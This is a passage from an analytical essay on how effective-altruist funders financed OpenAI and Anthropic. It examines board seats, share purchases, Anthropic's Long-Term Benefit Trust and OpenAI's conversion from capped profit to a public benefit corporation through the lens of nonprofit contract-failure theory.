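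## Effective-altruist funders: a board seat at OpenAI and shares in Anthropic

Open Philanthropy, another of OpenAI's donors, did publish its reasons when it gave. In March 2017 the grantmaker, which mainly directs the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. That was about four fifths of what Musk gave, and equal to more than a fifth of all the contributions OpenAI's nonprofit declared up to 2020.

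### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant was "not an investment" and gave the funder no equity in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's staff expected most of the benefit to come from a board seat. Their executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee the lab's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. The staff thought the money alone would probably do some good, but they based their case for the grant on the partnership.

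OpenAI originally approached the funders for money for safety research, and they proposed general support and a closer relationship instead. A grant earmarked for safety would have been easier to trace in OpenAI's accounts. But a recipient can respond to an earmarked gift by spending less of its own money on the same thing, as Ellman observed of universities.

OpenAI's legal form hardly figures in Open Philanthropy's reasoning. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organizations that were openly working toward transformative AI (AI that would change society profoundly), advancing the state of the art, and employing top researchers. It thought the best fits were OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014. A charitable funder can give to a nonprofit more easily than to a company, so OpenAI's form may have mattered without anyone thinking to discuss it. Still, the staff planned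 to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had changed anything, whether OpenAI was still a leader in research, and how far its leadership agreed with them about risk. A donor who relied on the nondistribution constraint would also have asked whether OpenAI was still bound by it.

Open Philanthropy had good reason to want a seat on OpenAI's board. It had disagreed with the emphasis in OpenAI's launch statement on distributing AI as broadly as possible, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since moved closer to this view, but Open Philanthropy's staff expected to disagree with OpenAI's leaders again. They also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help them react to events. A board seat is useful when nobody can specify a promise in advance, because a director can respond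 to situations the donor did not foresee.

Open Philanthropy paid for a say in the laboratory, so it was not relying on the legal form alone. This is much closer to Ellman's view of large patrons than to Hansmann's.

### What a board seat could not secure

A director has one vote and owes loyalty to the organization and its mission, even if a donor's grant secured the seat. Karnofsky could argue for more safety research and careful study of future policy problems, as he planned to, but he could not promise Open Philanthropy that the other directors would listen.

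Karnofsky was also unusually close to the people he would oversee. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant page before publication. Living with two of the lab's researchers would let him hear things that no annual report contains, but might make it harder for him to oppose them. Fama and Jensen expected large donors on a board to protect the small ones. A small donor who read the disclosure could reasonably have concluded either that Karnofsky was well placed to do this or that he was too close to the researchers.

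The next month, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (not the investor Reid Hoffman) made a harsher criticism in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He reasoned that if the money was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI as an AI safety venture, and that the two organizations were validating each other. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

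The premise looks weaker now that the tax filings are public, because $10 million a year was about 30 percent of the contributions OpenAI's nonprofit declared for 2017. But Hoffman's worry about endorsement still applies. Other people may have trusted OpenAI more because a funder known for its concern about AI risk had joined the board, whether or not Karnofsky could change anything at OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also saw a danger in having too much influence. If it supplied most of a grantee's budget, it might have to choose between giving advice that nobody else would balance and leaving the grantee with almost no accountability. It was comfortable with OpenAI because OpenAI had other sources of money, but this also meant that OpenAI could disappoint Open Philanthropy and still have funding.

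Open Philanthropy's staff planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether their involvement was helping to make it one. The grant page gives no results. Karnofsky later described the seat as a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and agreed that faster progress in AI leaves the world less time to prepare. Neither remark answers the staff's questions, which may have no clear answer, since a director who raises concerns in private can rarely show what the board would have done otherwise.

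In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and their colleagues founded Anthropic, which meant that family members of Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, were leading a rival lab. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year, and Fortune (2025) reports that he has since joined Anthropic.

### Buying shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's first funders got shares, which a nonprofit cannot sell. In May 2021 the company raised $124 million in its Series A, a start-up's first large sale of shares. Anthropic (2021) named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. The others included Moskovitz, the trader James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit grantmaker. Not all of these investors were effective altruists, but the people most worried about AI were prominent among them.

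The Series B followed in 2022 and raised $580 million. Anthropic said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's best-known donors. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz as a participant this time. FTX's $500 million made up about 86 percent of the round. The American Bankruptcy Institute dates FTX's purchase to 2021, but Anthropic did not announce the round until 2022.

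The purchases of Anthropic shares were investments, even if some buyers had charitable motives. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic may distribute profits, and its investors can gain by selling their shares for more than they paid.

The investors' voting rights are harder to establish. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said that holders of Series B stock had none. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's study of the company's charter, found that some other investors, the holders of voting preferred stock (a class of shares that start-up investors usually buy), elected one of the seven directors before Anthropic went public. Public accounts do not show whether Tallinn's and Moskovitz's Series A shares belonged to this class. Moskovitz was also a board observer, so he could attend meetings but not vote.

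| | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Anthropic's Series A | Anthropic's Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Amount | $30 million over three years | $124 million | $580 million |
| Claim on profits | None | Yes | Yes |
| Formal say | One board seat | Unclear; Moskovitz was an observer without a vote | None |
| Way out | Decline to renew | Sell the shares | Sell the shares |

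### Why they did not hold out for a nonprofit

Contract-failure theory predicts that people this worried about a laboratory would have wanted it to be a nonprofit, as it does for DeepMind's early backers. Several of Anthropic's funders were rich enough to bargain for that.

One reason the funders did not get a nonprofit is that nobody was offering one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which had already created a capped-profit company because donations were not enough. They raised $124 million in one round, nearly as much as the total contributions OpenAI's nonprofit had declared over five years. The Series B brought their total to more than five times that amount. A donor might have given a nonprofit Anthropic $10 million, but probably nobody would have given it $500 million.

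The need for capital explains why the founders wanted a company better than it explains why people who feared AI agreed to help finance one when they could have stayed away. Tallinn has since answered this criticism. He thinks well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he and Moskovitz had refused. As he understands it, the founders did not want the venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic could have had careful or careless shareholders, but it would not have been a nonprofit.

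Tallinn made the same argument about DeepMind. It is just as hard to check here, and it is convenient for an investor. He accepts that having such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he is unsure. If it did, his investment strengthened the company as well as keeping out someone else's money.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in work that he thought increased the danger, or become biased in its favor. A nonprofit Anthropic would have removed the risk of bias, since a donor has no shares to protect. But it would still have been building advanced AI, and contract-failure theory does little to address objections to the product itself.

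Personal trust is another explanation, since some of these people, such as Karnofsky and the Amodeis, had close ties. Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests that trust can replace the ban on distributing profits when a funder is sure the founders' consciences are strong enough. In the earlier numerical example, founders who lost 1 for each unit of missing quality delivered quality of 1 in a company and 2 in a nonprofit. If their consciences were three times as strong, they would deliver the full quality of 3 in either.

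But good work may become more expensive. If each improvement in quality came to cost three times as much, perhaps because caution now meant losing customers to a rival, the same conscientious founders would deliver quality of only 1 in a company, but 2 in a nonprofit. The funder may have judged the founders' characters correctly and still come to wish they were banned from distributing profits. The political scientist Sarah Kreps made a similar point about Anthropic, telling ABC News that the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly".

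Judging character is also difficult. In 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff described OpenAI's leadership as "highly value-aligned with us". By 2021, some of the people they trusted most had left to start a competitor.

The desire for influence explains less of this funding. FTX put in most of the money in the Series B and received no votes. Moskovitz could ask questions as an observer, and Tallinn could call the founders, but DeepMind's early backers had similar access and could not prevent its sale. These funders also accepted weaker formal rights than Open Philanthropy had obtained from OpenAI for a much smaller sum, which is hard to explain if influence was their main aim. They may have expected friendship to work better than votes, but that too would have depended on trust.

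### Profits that go to charity

Shares could also pay for more philanthropy. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $10 million and thinks an AI company has a 5 percent chance of growing a hundredfold. If the funder gives the money to a nonprofit laboratory, none of it comes back. If the funder buys shares instead, the company can spend the $10 million on the same research, and the funder can expect, on average, to have $50 million to give away later.

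Tallinn adds that his giving is needed more if AI progresses faster. AI shares would likely be worth more then, so they work a little like insurance. A gift to a nonprofit laboratory gives the donor no such return.

But this insurance is of little use if it pays out too late. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), Tallinn acknowledged that this was a big constraint on his philanthropy. If advanced AI had arrived very soon, he might never have turned his shares into grants. The investment could also do more harm than the later grants could repair, and he accepts that it is often uncertain whether such spending helps or hurts.

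The legal scholars Anup Malani and Eric Posner had already defended mixing profit and charity in *The Case for For-Profit Charities* (2007). They accepted that there can be good reasons to subsidize charitable work, but saw none for American tax law to reserve the subsidy for nonprofits. They argued that the ban on distributing profits weakens cost control, so a company might feed the hungry more cheaply than a charity does. Founders could still adopt the ban to attract donors who valued it, even without a tax break for doing so. Their examples included Google.org, which Google had set up as a for-profit philanthropic arm.

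Their critics doubted both the tax reform and the savings. James Hines, Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols warned in *The Attack on Nonprofit Status* (2010) that giving charities' tax benefits to companies would invite tax avoidance. Benjamin Leff argued in *The Case Against For-Profit Charity* (2012) that a charity can already tie its managers' pay to results, so it does not need shareholders to motivate them. Hansmann's theory also suggests that donors who cannot check a company's work cannot tell whether it saved money by being more efficient or by doing worse work.

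The debate only partly fits Anthropic, which sold shares to its early funders rather than seeking charitable gifts. Its first investors bought their shares without a tax deduction, although Malani and Posner thought the tax system was holding back for-profit charity. American investors could expect some tax benefit later if they donated the shares, since a donor who gives appreciated shares to a public charity can generally deduct the shares' full value and avoid tax on the gain.

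The investors' plans for their profits have a stronger connection to contract-failure theory. A shareholder who gives every dollar of gain to charity has in effect accepted a private nondistribution constraint, but it binds only that shareholder. If such people own 10 percent of a company and the managers save $100 by skimping on safety, $10 of the gain may eventually reach charity, while the other owners are free to keep $90. A nondistribution constraint on the company itself would have kept the whole $100 inside the organization.

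### A trust that came after the money

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, after both rounds. The trust was to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, for the trust when it closed its Series C, the round after Bankman-Fried's. These shares let the trustees elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority.

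The trust could have been a reason for Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX to buy shares only if the founders had told them to expect something like it. In the Series B announcement, Daniela Amodei said the company was working to ensure it had the culture and governance to develop safe AI as it grew, which suggests that the arrangements were still unfinished.

The trust could offer some protection against the other shareholders to a funder who had already paid. Hansmann's constraint keeps profits from the people in control. The trust instead gives control of the board to people who receive no profits, so a trustee who approves a risky product does not get richer when the share price rises. The trust and the PBC form together also give the board some freedom to refuse a buyer. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that Twitter's directors could hardly have turned down Elon Musk's very high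 offer even if they had distrusted him, and that a public benefit charter is meant to keep directors out of that position.

The trust could not stop profits from reaching the founders and staff, who run the company day to day and own shares in it. It also gave the early funders no enforceable promise. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops examined the structure in October 2026. Anthropic has acknowledged that a large enough majority of its shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe in case the design was flawed. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished agreement.

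People also disagree about how much the trust does in practice. Its defenders point out that Anthropic consults the trust about changes to its safety policy and gives it reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. Critics reply that the right to appoint directors means little if the trustees defer to the company's leaders. They also complain that the trust has been slow to use its power, and in October 2026 one of its four board seats had been empty since May.

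Anthropic changed its rules after collecting the money, as Glaeser and Shleifer had warned a founder might, but the change added a safeguard that funders worried about safety would probably have welcomed. A company that can add a safeguard may be able to weaken it later, though, and Anthropic revised its structure again when it went public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" on its cover. The seven founders own a company that holds a single new share, Class F. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Neither Class F nor Class T has any claim on profits. Employees other than the founders receive another special class of shares that can vote only on limited matters.

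Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that, in practice, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can decide who fills the other three seats. One of the five trustee positions was vacant at the time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

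If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence depends partly on the restraint of large stockholders. An early funder who trusted the founders might not mind, but the trust would be much less useful to one who wanted protection from them, as Musk did at OpenAI in September 2017.

### What became of the shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the people winding it up had a duty to raise money for its creditors. FTX held about 7.8 percent of Anthropic when a court approved the sale of the stake, according to ABI. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that 24 buyers agreed to take 29.5 million shares. The largest buyer, the Abu Dhabi investment company ATIC Third International Investment, agreed to buy $500 million worth. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports that the estate later sold its last 15 million shares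 for about $452 million, and that the venture capital firm G Squared bought the most.

The sales brought in about $1.34 billion in total for shares that had cost $500 million. Fortune reports that the proceeds of the first sale went toward repaying FTX's customers. The buyers did not inherit whatever plans Bankman-Fried had for the profits. Relying on well-meaning shareholders is risky because they can die, go bankrupt or change their minds, and the next buyer may care only about the return. The nondistribution constraint still binds an organization after a donor is gone.

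Tallinn was disappointed with Anthropic and the other laboratories, but he did not entirely renounce his strategy. By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, according to Semafor. More recently he has said that a world in which he had declined to invest in Anthropic does not seem obviously better to him, though he allows that the difference may not be apparent yet.

Moskovitz went further to avoid profiting. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally gain from selling it, according to the New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The shares would have been worth billions of dollars by the IPO. In a statement to the newspaper, he said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow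 down.

The transfer is better evidence of his motives than the statement, because it cost him a fortune. It fits his long record of giving, but it came about four years after the purchase, so it does not prove what he intended in 2021. It did not make Anthropic more like a nonprofit, since the company can still distribute profits to its shareholders, one of which is now a charity. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check what it will do with the money. If it pays for AI safety work, its budget will depend on the value of Anthropic's shares, and that work may need to criticize Anthropic.

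The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts that pledge at $112 billion, based on the IPO price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Keeping the promise would leave them about $28 billion of their roughly $140 billion in combined holdings, or an average of $4 billion each. Anthropic also plans to set aside 5 percent of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion at that price, for a public benefit fund. When employees donate shares, the company matches them with shares of its own. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring of 2027.

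These promises could direct a great deal of money to charity, but they are a poor substitute for the nondistribution constraint. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the temptation to skimp depends on how much the founder values a dollar of surplus. A founder who plans to give away 80 cents of that dollar may value those 80 cents as much as a selfish owner would. A founder who believes each donated dollar will save lives might even want profits more than a selfish owner does, and accept greater risks in the laboratory to earn them.

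The early funders' part in Anthropic has meanwhile shrunk relative to that of its commercial partners. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the shares after the offering and Google 13.4 percent. Both hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, so they can profit from its growth as suppliers as well as shareholders. Their contracts give them some rights that their shares do not, although Zinner notes that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure the company.

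## How OpenAI's restructuring moved value beyond the constraint

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still has a nondistribution constraint. But investors and employees hold shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the business that the nonprofit's donors helped to start. The constraint applies only to the nonprofit, and OpenAI moved its staff, its technology and most of its future profits into companies that are allowed to pay their owners.

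Suppose a relief charity owns trucks, warehouses and a good method of preserving food. It moves them all into a new company, keeps 26 percent of the shares, and sells the rest to investors, whose money buys more trucks. If the company later pays out $100 of profit, the charity gets $26, which it must use for relief work, and the investors get $74 to use as they like. The charity has still obeyed the rule against paying its own earnings to insiders. If it had kept its assets, it would have kept the whole surplus, but without the trucks the investors paid for, that surplus might have been only $20.

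OpenAI went through a longer version of this:

| Date | What changed | Who could receive a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Donors funded a nonprofit | Nobody; it had to stay in the nonprofit |
| 2019 | Staff and technology moved to OpenAI LP | Investors and staff up to a limit, then the nonprofit |
| 2019–2023 | Microsoft invested $13 billion | Microsoft too, up to limits of its own |
| 2025 | The business became a PBC | All shareholders without limit, including the Foundation |

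### The transfer of 2019

OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, was a limited partnership in which investors put in money and the nonprofit ran the business. According to the court order on FindLaw, the nonprofit transferred all its employees to the new company, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed. In return, the nonprofit received control of the company and a right to any profits above the cap. Donors had contributed about $97 million to the nonprofit by the end of 2018, and apart from rent and computing bills, that money had paid for the employees and technology it transferred.

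American tax law allowed this under a rule that Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, traces to a 1998 ruling, which followed years of pressure from nonprofit hospitals in need of private capital. The rule lets a charity form a joint venture with investors and share the profits, provided that the charity can run the venture for the public benefit. The charity must show that the venture serves its purpose better, but not that it needs the investors. Jones calls what remains a watered-down version of the nondistribution constraint and concludes that in practice there was no limit on how much profit OpenAI could pass on.

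If Jones is right, the cap on profits came from OpenAI's agreements with its investors, not from charity law. It therefore protected donors less than the constraint it replaced, because the parties to an agreement can usually change it, and the donors were not parties to this one.

The terms did ask investors for unusual concessions. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, notes that OpenAI told them in the agreements to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The company had no duty to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash in research, and its operating agreement gave the mission precedence over profit. But the limit on returns was 100 times the investment. An investor who reached it in ten years would have earned about 58 percent a year, so the limit would matter only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well.

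Donors may not have understood how high the cap was. Altman sent Musk a draft announcement that used the phrase "capped-profit", but the judge found no evidence that he told Musk the size of the cap or informed him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. A donor who read the phrase without the number could easily have assumed that returns would be modest.

In 2018, Kevin Scott of Microsoft wondered whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's plans. He was reacting to a different proposal, for a business that would sell hardware and services for training AI, so his remark is not direct evidence about OpenAI LP. But his worry about a closed business built on a donor-funded effort fits the 2019 transfer well.

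### What Microsoft could earn

The court order gives the main terms of Microsoft's investments, in billions of dollars:

| Date | Investment | Limit on returns | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| March 2021 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| January 2023 | 10 | 60 at first | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 92 | about 7 |

The later investments had much tighter limits on returns than the first, presumably because OpenAI was by then a safer bet and could bargain harder. A return of six times the investment over ten years is about 20 percent a year, which a successful technology company might well exceed, so these limits could have reduced Microsoft's profit.

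The 2023 limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would have reached about $179 billion by January 2030, nearly 18 times the investment. The longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more Microsoft could collect before reaching the limit.

Microsoft could also gain in ways that no limit on profits covered. Under the 2019 agreement, it would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the company. Much of what OpenAI spent on research would therefore become Microsoft's revenue. The agreement also gave Microsoft a one-year exclusive license to sell one of OpenAI's models, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. OpenAI may have got good value from these deals, since it needed the computers. But a donor who wants to know where the money goes has to look at supply contracts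 and licenses as well as dividends.

By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman was sharing plans with Microsoft for another restructuring. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". Tax law can penalize a charity that serves private interests too much, and OpenAI was becoming more commercial. The nonprofit could have reduced that risk by limiting what private parties gained, but the plan was to do it by ending the charity's control, which would not have helped a donor who was relying on the charity.

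### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

An OpenAI witness testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors and employees had to receive this amount before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Microsoft's three limits add up to $92 billion, so if the figure covers its later investments, most of the capped returns were allotted to other investors and employees.

The table compares, in billions of dollars, the cap with the 26 percent stake that the Foundation received in 2025. It assumes that the cap was exactly $250 billion, that the nonprofit got nothing below the cap and everything above it, and that OpenAI would have paid out the same total under both arrangements. It ignores taxes and the timing of payments.

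| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 300 | 50 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 260 |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit when the total is about $338 billion. The nonprofit does better with shares below that total and would have done better with the cap above it, by $490 billion in the last row. So in 2025 it exchanged a claim on enormous profits for a smaller share of profits of any size.

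The real cap probably left less for the nonprofit than this table shows. "North of $250 billion" is a minimum, Microsoft's 2023 limit was rising, and each new investor under the old terms would have added to the total. If the cap had grown to $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing if profits were $300 billion, and $500 billion if they were $1 trillion. The break-even point would then have been about $676 billion.

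OpenAI justified dropping the cap in May 2025 by arguing that it had made sense when one laboratory seemed likely to dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not when there were many strong competitors. The argument has some force, because competition makes it less likely that any one company's profits will exceed the cap, and a claim on the excess has value only if they do.

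Investors still seem to expect very large profits. By late 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is hard to justify unless it eventually pays out far more than $338 billion. On that evidence the nonprofit gave up a great deal. But these investors were buying uncapped shares, and they might have paid much less for capped ones or not invested at all. If OpenAI could never have earned $1 trillion under the old terms, then the $750 billion in the table was never available, and the Foundation's $260 billion is a gain. The disagreement over value depends largely on what OpenAI could have earned under those terms, which nobody can check.

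The cap also gave the nonprofit a financial incentive to favor risky plans. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between a safe plan that would pay out $250 billion and a risky one with a 10 percent chance of paying out $1 trillion and a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. Under the cap, the nonprofit would get nothing from the safe plan and an average of $75 billion from the risky one. With 26 percent of the shares instead, it would get $65 billion from the safe plan and an average of $26 billion from the risky one. The directors had a duty to the mission and may never have reasoned this way, but it is unwise to reward long shots at a laboratory working on a dangerous technology.

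### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Under its plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would lose control, keep a minority stake, and support charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Chan Loui, the terms of a $40 billion funding round in April 2025 meant OpenAI might have to return $20 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year.

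Glaeser and Shleifer had worried about founders who convert a nonprofit to keep its profits, but at OpenAI much of the pressure to convert came from later investors, who could still withhold $20 billion. The donors had no similar leverage because they had already given their money.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI dropped part of the plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the profit caps and made the Foundation one shareholder among several, with a 26 percent stake. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), by the law professor Ofer Eldar and the business scholar Mark Ørberg, reports that the Foundation appoints the PBC's entire board. A shareholder with a stake that size would normally have much less power.

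After the May announcement, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, doubting that power over the board would be enough. Its signatories included a former OpenAI employee and a law professor who studies PBCs. Under the old agreement, the company had to put the mission first, but a PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests, whoever appoints them. If the Foundation dismissed a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

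The letter also pointed out that a controlling shareholder does not run a company. Shareholders mostly elect directors and vote on major transactions, whereas before 2025 the nonprofit's board could manage the business directly. The letter warned that, by default, the plan would also end a commitment that any AGI OpenAI built would belong to the nonprofit. The campaign wrote the letter five months before the terms were final, and the attorneys general then attached conditions that addressed some of these concerns. But the letter identifies two things the nonprofit had before that shares do not provide: a company with a duty to put the mission first, and direct power to manage that company.

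### The Foundation's wealth and its grants

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, reports that this total is more than the Gates Foundation has. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, although each sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage unless it also receives more shares.

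The OpenAI Foundation's grants have been small compared with its assets. It gave about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.02 percent of what it owned at the end of that year. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations across the United States, which must account for nearly all of that total. The Foundation added $9.5 million in a second round and committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026.

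Larger sums have followed. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, the effects of AI on jobs, "AI resilience" (helping society cope as AI advances) and community programs. TMTPost reports that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The money counts toward a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, equal to about 15 percent of the stake's value at the end of 2025.

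American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, or more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this rule does not apply to it. It also has a practical reason to spend less, since it cannot easily sell shares in a private company.

An IPO would make selling shares easier. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed the first papers for one. Three months later, Altman ruled out an offering in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on working out how the industry and governments could cooperate.

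Money may also have been a consideration. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. A smaller round followed in November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). By December OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion and expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

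### An endowment, or a say in how to build AI

OpenAI's supporters can argue that the donors did very well. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, OpenAI described the Foundation as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world when it completed the restructuring. Donors contributed $133 million up to 2020, and five years later the Foundation held about $167 billion, or about $1,250 for every dollar they gave. Investors' money paid for most of that growth, so it was not a return on the gifts alone. But a laboratory funded only by donations would probably have far less than $167 billion to spend.

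Musk has compared OpenAI to a group that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest and then becomes a lumber company. Jones thinks the comparison is unfair if Musk objects only to OpenAI making a lot of money, because charities may earn large profits, as Harvard does. But Harvard has to reserve its profits for education and research, while the owners of roughly three quarters of OpenAI's shares can use theirs however they like.

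A bigger problem with the lumber comparison is that the restructuring left the charity with a fortune. In Musk's story, the equivalent would be a lumber company that gives a quarter of its profits to hospitals. Some donors to the rainforest group might think this a good outcome, but those who gave to save trees would not.

According to Chan Loui, OpenAI says it has changed its activities but not its purpose, because the nonprofit will still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. She finds this plausible for a charity with a general purpose. But she thinks OpenAI's purpose was much more specific, and that the nonprofit's main activity was overseeing how the company developed AI. Making grants for health and education is useful, but it doesn't provide that oversight.

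She and the law professor Jill Horwitz set out what a fair exchange would require in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). The nonprofit should receive the full market value of its assets, including compensation for losing control and a share of the value OpenAI expected to create. Most of its board members should have no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work should include monitoring AI companies, including OpenAI, and reporting on them. This work would have kept the charity close to its original job even after it lost control of OpenAI.

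Both articles appeared before OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, so their strongest objection no longer fully applies. The Foundation can appoint every director, which gives it some ability to influence how OpenAI builds AI. It remains unclear how the Foundation will want to use that ability now that it depends on the company's profits.

In Eldar and Ørberg's view, the nonprofit's core function before 2025 was to govern the business so that it developed AI in the interests of humanity. They think it now resembles the European foundations behind Carlsberg and IKEA, which pursue charitable goals while a company they control competes for profit. OpenAI can therefore present a controversial military contract as a way to earn money for charity, whereas Anthropic's trust cannot justify one that way because it receives no profits.

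Suppose OpenAI's managers could save $100 by doing less safety testing. Under the old cap, the nonprofit would have gained nothing as long as total profits stayed below $250 billion. It now gains $26, which might pay for medical research. As with the pledges of Anthropic's founders, the directors of the Foundation might be more willing to approve the cut because of the good the money could do. The other shareholders, including staff, would receive the remaining $74, with no cap on their total returns. This strengthens the temptation to cut testing, much as a higher d does in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

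The Foundation's directors may resist this. Their charity's purpose is still to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and a disaster would wipe out the company's value and their reputations. But a disaster would also hurt ordinary shareholders, so the Foundation is not unusual in fearing one.

### What happened when hospitals and insurers converted

Before OpenAI restructured, many American nonprofit hospitals and health insurers had converted to for-profit companies in the 1990s and 2000s. The usual remedy was to give the fair value of the nonprofit's assets to charity.

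Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, took a route much like OpenAI's. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and at first nothing went to charity. Consumer groups and the state regulator objected, and in 1996 a full conversion gave more than $3 billion to two new health foundations, which have funded health work in California ever since. Payments like this can preserve the wealth a nonprofit has built up.

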